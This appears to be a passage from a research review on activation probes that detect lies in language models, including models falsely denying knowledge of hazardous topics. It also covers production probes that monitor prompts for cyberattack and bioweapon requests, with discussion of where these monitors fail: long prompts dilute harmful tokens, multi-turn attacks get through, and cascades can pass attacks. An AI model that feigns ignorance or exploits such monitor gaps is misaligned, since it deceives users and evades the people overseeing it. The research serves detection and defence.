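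A probe can fail on the second dataset without relying on a shortcut. One that detected literal truth perfectly would rank that dataset exactly backwards, because the labels are not based on literal truth. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as one would expect from labels that partly reverse the meaning of truth. The sycophantic lies are a better test, and the model's own training seems to contribute to the failure there. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

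When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it. They are right in the sense that one set of weights can handle every dataset, but this doesn't establish that the model has a single representation of truth. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, a probe can add up several directions that each matter for only one dataset. Ying and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the general direction was bad at steering the model's answers. The joint probe had also trained on examples of every kind it was tested on, so its success is little evidence that it would detect a new kind of lie.

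Kumar claims to have "decisively rejected" the idea of a single direction, partly because a probe restricted to the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 on instructed lies. But the weights of any linear probe define a single direction, and Kumar's ordinary probes scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The experiment shows only that the useful direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal direction, though the doubts about layers still apply.

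The geometry of the probes does predict which transfers will work. Ying and colleagues compare the weights w_A of a probe trained on dataset A with the weights w_B of one trained on dataset B, using

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine of the angle between the weights. The reason is fairly simple. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe from B classifies B almost perfectly, then another probe will do well on B to the extent that its scores agree. The measure is useful for understanding a failure, but a developer can't use it to predict one on a new kind of deception, because computing w_B requires labelled examples of that kind.

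Training on several kinds of deception is still the most promising approach. In Al Zami and colleagues' leave-one-dataset-out test on Llama 3.3 70B, the average AUROC was about 0.92, which is a good result. That average excludes one especially difficult dataset, which shows how a probe can still fail.

### Denials of knowledge

The difficult dataset is part of Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. In this dataset, models are asked whether they know the answer to a hazardous question, for example about biological weapons, and they often say no although they give the right answer in other contexts. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the benchmark's standard probe, trained on instructed lies, had an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials from Llama 3.3 70B.

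*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports similar results on Mistral Small, where five kinds of probe, at two depths, all scored between 0.12 and 0.19. One was based on Bürger and colleagues' two dimensions, so that remedy for negation doesn't extend to this kind of lie. Probes scored 0.94 to 0.95 when they were trained on labelled examples from the dataset itself and applied to a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

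Wording could explain most of the reversal. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, whereas most of the honest responses are not. Labeling every denial a lie would give an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, and labeling every denial honest would give 0.084. A probe trained on confident false claims might well give "I do not know" a low deception score, much as the second rule would.

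The layer matters here too. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at the model's middle layer, and it ranked the denials well. But the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary answers, was wrong here, and the probe caught none of the lies.

To remove the effect of wording, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest denials that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They also built a new direction from questions that the model can certainly answer and questions that nobody could answer, each followed by that same denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. It seems to detect whether the model knows the answer, which is one of the two things that make a denial a lie. The six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested at a strict threshold each caught fewer than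 half of the benchmark's lies on every model.

### Doubts about the labels

All these comparisons assume that the examples labelled deceptive are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often can't be sure of this. Chughtai also worked on Apollo's probes. The paper is about *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and it identifies three ways an apparent example may not qualify.

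Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without any view about what its predator believes, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding just as simply to the name. To distinguish a reflex from an attempt to mislead, researchers need to change what the other party appears to believe and check whether the behaviour changes too.

A model that gives a false answer in these tests may be role-playing rather than deceiving anyone. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret agent who must reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene in which it snaps to attention and describes its own steady voice before it delivers the lie. The model may have treated the prompt as fiction, in which case it was no more deceptive than an actor speaking false lines. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether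 such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The insider-trading scenario has the same problem, because it gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot.

Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Liars' Bench defines a lie as an assertion that contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, an Alibaba model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is a mistake, not a lie. With MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

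If these doubts are justified, some transfer failures have nothing to do with shortcuts. A probe that detected a real intention to deceive would correctly ignore a model acting out a scene, but it would score badly on a dataset that labels the scene deceptive. Good transfer between role play and insider trading is also ambiguous, because the probe could be detecting acting in both instead of deception.

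Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds. Detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent provides more examples, but someone still has to establish what the model believes. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are fairly reliable for current models, but a detector tested on them might work only when the model has stated its intention. Fine-tuning a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it doesn't guarantee that it holds the belief. They see more promise in models that take actions, because actions that contradict a model's statements give evidence about its beliefs that conversation alone cannot.

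## Probes built for deployment

It is easier to tell whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack than whether a model meant to deceive someone. Companies also have to check every message for such requests, and do so cheaply. Teams at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the research programme LASR Labs built probes for this purpose and tested them on data chosen to differ from the training data. Their probes held up better than most of those in the last three sections.

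### Requests for cyberattacks sent to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. Someone who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked is probably a student or a security engineer.

The training set had only 3,175 examples. Of these, 41 were attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and none was a long prompt. The test data differed in several ways:

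- Long prompts surrounded a request with source code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
- Multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious later. Harmless conversations about security served as a contrast.
- The ordinary short prompts came from a different Google product than those in the training data, and all of them were about coding.
- Two further sets contained attacks that someone had disguised.

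### Why averaging misses a short passage

The simplest probe in the comparison scores every token and averages the scores. For a prompt of n tokens with activations h_j,

s = (1/n) Σ w·h_j

Suppose that k tokens belong to a harmful request and score a on average, while the others score −c. Then

s = −c + (k/n)(a + c)

The second term shrinks as the prompt gets longer, so for any threshold above −c, the probe misses the request if the prompt is long enough, however blatant the request is.

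An attention probe uses a weighted average instead:

s = Σ exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation after a small neural network has processed it, v gives the token's score and q determines its weight. The Gemini version adds up several such averages. Even with this weighting, a long enough prompt dilutes the harmful tokens. If a harmful token has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, 20 harmful tokens count as much as 3,000 ordinary ones. They dominate the average in a prompt of 50 tokens but barely affect it in one of 900,000.

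The team's MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum:

s = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Each of several heads h has its own weights v_h and contributes the score of its highest-scoring token. Extra text can raise this maximum but can't lower it. If each ordinary token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 50 tokens has a 0.005% chance of causing a false alarm, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

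As a compromise, the researchers also averaged within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and took the highest average, a design they call a rolling attention probe. The table compares the four methods on invented prompts in which harmful tokens score +8, ordinary tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0.

| Method | 20 harmful tokens among 50 | 20 harmful tokens in a row among 900,000 | 900,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores +8 |
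|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +2.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention, harmful tokens weighted 150 times | +7.9 | −0.97 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Highest ten-token average | +8 | +8 | −0.1 |

Only the last method gets all three right. The example uses plain averages within the windows, but the Gemini probe uses weighted averages. These give less protection if the stray token also gets a high weight.

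### Results on long prompts and conversations

The table gives results for six probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt. "Running average" is a linear probe that halves the influence of earlier tokens at each step and takes the highest value the average reaches. The last column is a weighted average over all nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

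| Classifier | FPR, ordinary short prompts | FPR, ordinary long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
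| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The two averaging probes failed on long attacks, as expected from the formulas. MultiMax caught nearly all of these attacks but also flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. A version with twice as many heads flagged 82.1% of those ordinary prompts.

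The rolling attention probe caught 97% of long attacks at a false positive rate of 1.2%, without training on any long prompts. Its training data therefore contained enough information to recognise the attacks. The attention probe failed because of how it combined the tokens, so a shortcut is not needed to explain the failure. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit into the accelerators' memory.

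The rolling attention probe still missed multi-turn attacks about three times as often as short ones. The running-average probe missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.4% of the harmless security conversations. The training set had 41 multi-turn attacks, so a lack of examples is a plausible cause, but the researchers don't report adding more.

The paper claims that one variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but its table doesn't support this. The variant's weighted error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The better argument for the probes is that they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

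### Automated search, repeated training and a second opinion

Besides changing the design by hand, the researchers tried three other techniques. One was a search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the highest-scoring versions as examples for the next round. After about 2,500 candidates, the best design had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe the search started from. This design also relied on maxima. The search had scored candidates partly on long prompts, which gave the design an advantage over one developed without them. When the researchers resampled their training runs, they could not distinguish the design from the rolling attention probe.

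Another technique was to train each probe 100 times from different random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest validation error. This reduced test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical run, although the median reduction was only 0.3. The run with the lowest test error was often much better than the one kept, so validation error predicted test error imperfectly.

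The third was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier handles the clear cases and an expensive one the rest. It has two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower one passes, a prompt above the upper one triggers an alarm, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges those in between. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. (The paper is also inconsistent about how many prompts go to Flash, with figures of about 3% and 8% for what seems to be the same cascade.)

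### Setting a threshold when attacks are rare

To choose a threshold, the Gemini researchers minimised a weighted average of error rates on the validation data:

Σ w_i × error_i / Σ w_i

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. (The published test errors fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still have the lowest error.)

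The heavy weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million short prompts are attacks. At the rates in the table, the rolling attention probe would catch 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Blocking every flagged prompt would be unreasonable, but sending them all to a stronger classifier would take little compute.

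The researchers also published results with missed attacks weighted one-fifth as heavily. The rolling attention probe's false positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7% for short attacks and from 26.3% to 39.4% for multi-turn attacks. A developer has to decide which of these errors matters more, because that can't be determined from a benchmark.

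A threshold also needs suitable validation data. The Gemini researchers validated on harmless prompts unrelated to coding and tested only on coding prompts. This makes their false-positive rates more credible than rates measured on the kind of data used to set the threshold. However, the validation data contained no long prompts, and at the same threshold MultiMax's false-positive rate rose from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.8% on long ones.

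### Conversations where much is at stake

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes entirely on synthetic text, about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the examples relied too much on particular words. So they first had it invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another teacher's pupils lose interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping wording and length as similar as possible within each pair. The researchers varied the tone, style, length and language across pairs.

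They also removed messages dominated by telltale words such as "trivial". A word-counting classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, so some surface cues remained.

The six test sets included medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health and requests to AI systems that use tools. The table gives average AUROCs for probes and for the same language models instructed to judge the stakes. The paper contains two different figures for each instructed model and doesn't explain the difference.

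| Language model | Probe on its activations | The model with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.877 or 0.916 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.929 or 0.970 |

A classifier based on word statistics, trained on the same synthetic messages, did much worse than the high-stakes probe on the test sets. Unlike Wang and colleagues' word-count baseline, this comparison covers new data, so it shows that the probe relied on more than vocabulary. Single words could still cause errors. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency".

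Two choices made the test easier than real use would be. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the label's meaning was unlikely to change between them, and the researchers discarded examples that GPT-4o gave middling scores. Results also varied between test sets. The probe did worse than nearly all the language models on the mental health posts, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why.

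McKenzie and colleagues then added labelled examples from the test sources to the training data. As few as 32 examples noticeably improved the probe, and with more it outperformed Llama 3.3 70B. The synthetic messages still helped when the training data included 256 real examples. They did not give the competing language models the same examples, so those models might have improved too.

The cascade from McKenzie and colleagues sends a language model a chosen share of conversations, those with probe scores closest to the median, and averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, checking 40% of the conversations gave the same AUROC as checking all of them. Using the median works here because half of each test set is high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would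 fall among ordinary ones. They advise against this selection rule in deployment and suggest a false positive rate of 20% to 40% for a first stage, which would still send a large part of the traffic to the second.

### A change of language

Wiryadi (2026) tested whether such probes work in a language missing from their training data. For a five-week course project, he translated the test sets into Indonesian and ran the probes without retraining them. The average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. By comparison, performance had fallen by between 6% and 13% when the probes moved from synthetic messages to natural text.

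McKenzie and colleagues wrote both messages of a pair in the same language, so language did not help a probe predict the label. This probably explains why the loss was small even though language was one of the strongest features in the feature-strength experiments, where it matched the label perfectly.

The translation test changes only the language, so its result is easy to interpret. The larger loss on natural text is harder to explain, because natural text differs from GPT-4o's messages in topic, length, format and difficulty, and nobody has measured the effects of these separately. Wiryadi used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation. He found nothing useful on Gemma, but on Llama some features loosely related to finance and technical infrastructure were 10% to 15% more common in the probe's errors.

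### Reused activations and separate classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic asked how much of a separate classifier's performance a developer can get from computation the main model has already done. They trained classifiers to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, in many languages and formats.

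About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts came from a fixed set of dangerous questions, some in formats that weren't in the training data. Another 2,500 came from external red-teamers, people hired to get dangerous answers out of Anthropic's models. Many of the harmless test prompts sounded dangerous.

The researchers measured recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Ordinary AUROC gives the first range less than 1% of the total weight. The table compares each method with separate classifiers of different sizes. The costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the true ones confidential.

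| Method | Extra computation | Performance on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier (0.6% extra) |
| Probe, highest running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% extra |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the running average |
| Main model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier that costs 25% extra |

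The third method appends a question to the prompt about whether the text contains biological dangers, then reads the activations at the end of the question. This makes the model process the prompt in relation to that question, which the ordinary harmful-prompt probes did not do.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried a two-stage system. If f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the cost for harmless traffic is

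total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

If the running-average probe runs first and passes 5% of prompts to a full-sized classifier, the two together use 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5%, of the main model's computation. The better first stages reduce computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

Cunningham and colleagues caution that the test doesn't show how the probes would fare against people trying to get past them, because the red-teamers had worked against other models and knew nothing about these classifiers. Probes might do worse than separate classifiers against such attacks because they are part of the model being attacked. A cascade adds another risk because the strong classifier never receives a prompt that the weak one has passed as harmless. The researchers say developers would need to test for these risks before relying on the method.

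### Noticing a shift after release

A developer can also watch for new kinds of data once a classifier is in use. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes. In 694 of 800 test combinations, the monitor raised an alarm on the shifted data and none on a matching stream of unshifted data. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the classifier.

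The monitor responded to paraphrased text within 28 to 35 steps for one type of classifier and 70 to 86 for another. It was slowest, at about 94 steps, when Llama Guard processed text that switched between languages. The paper suggests that Llama Guard's scores barely change when the language switches, which would be a strength of the classifier.

An alarm of this kind means that the scores have changed, but recall may not have fallen. A more serious problem is that recall can fall without setting off an alarm. If one in ten thousand messages is harmful, a probe could start missing all the harmful ones while the overall distribution of scores stayed almost the same.

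### Training data, validation data and thresholds

All three teams used varied training data, tested on data from other sources and paid attention to low false-positive rates. Wang and colleagues had trained each probe on one pair of datasets and tested it at the default threshold. The experiments isolate the effects of only some of the three teams' practices, so they don't show that all of them contributed to the better results.

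Adding training data from the new conditions is the best-supported fix. Training on long prompts repaired the attention probe for Gemini, adding 32 real examples improved the high-stakes probe, and training on several styles modestly improved Kumar's deception probes. In each case the developer knew which shift to prepare for. There is less evidence that varied training data protects against unknown shifts. When McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on a single tone, length, style or language, accuracy on the others barely fell, so the variety in their data may not explain why their probe transferred. The matched pairs in the data might explain it, but nobody trained a probe without them.

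No team compared validation on shifted data with ordinary validation, which uses data like the training data. Cunningham and colleagues did find that ordinary validation can mislead. Their retrained last layer had a much higher error in ordinary validation than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts, so a developer who chose by ordinary validation would have rejected the retrained layer.

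Setting the threshold for a low false positive rate makes the reported recall relevant to real use, but it cannot improve how the probe ranks inputs. There is better evidence for changing how a probe combines tokens than for either of these two practices, though none of the earlier studies of harmful prompts presented it as a remedy.

The deployment probes may also be less exceptional than they look. Fomin presents a leave-one-dataset-out AUROC of 0.912 as evidence of failure, while McKenzie and colleagues present 0.916 on new datasets as robust generalisation. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and averaging methods differ. But much of the difference in tone comes from the baseline. Fomin compared the result with a near-perfect cross-validation score, while McKenzie and colleagues compared theirs with what language models could achieve on the same new data.
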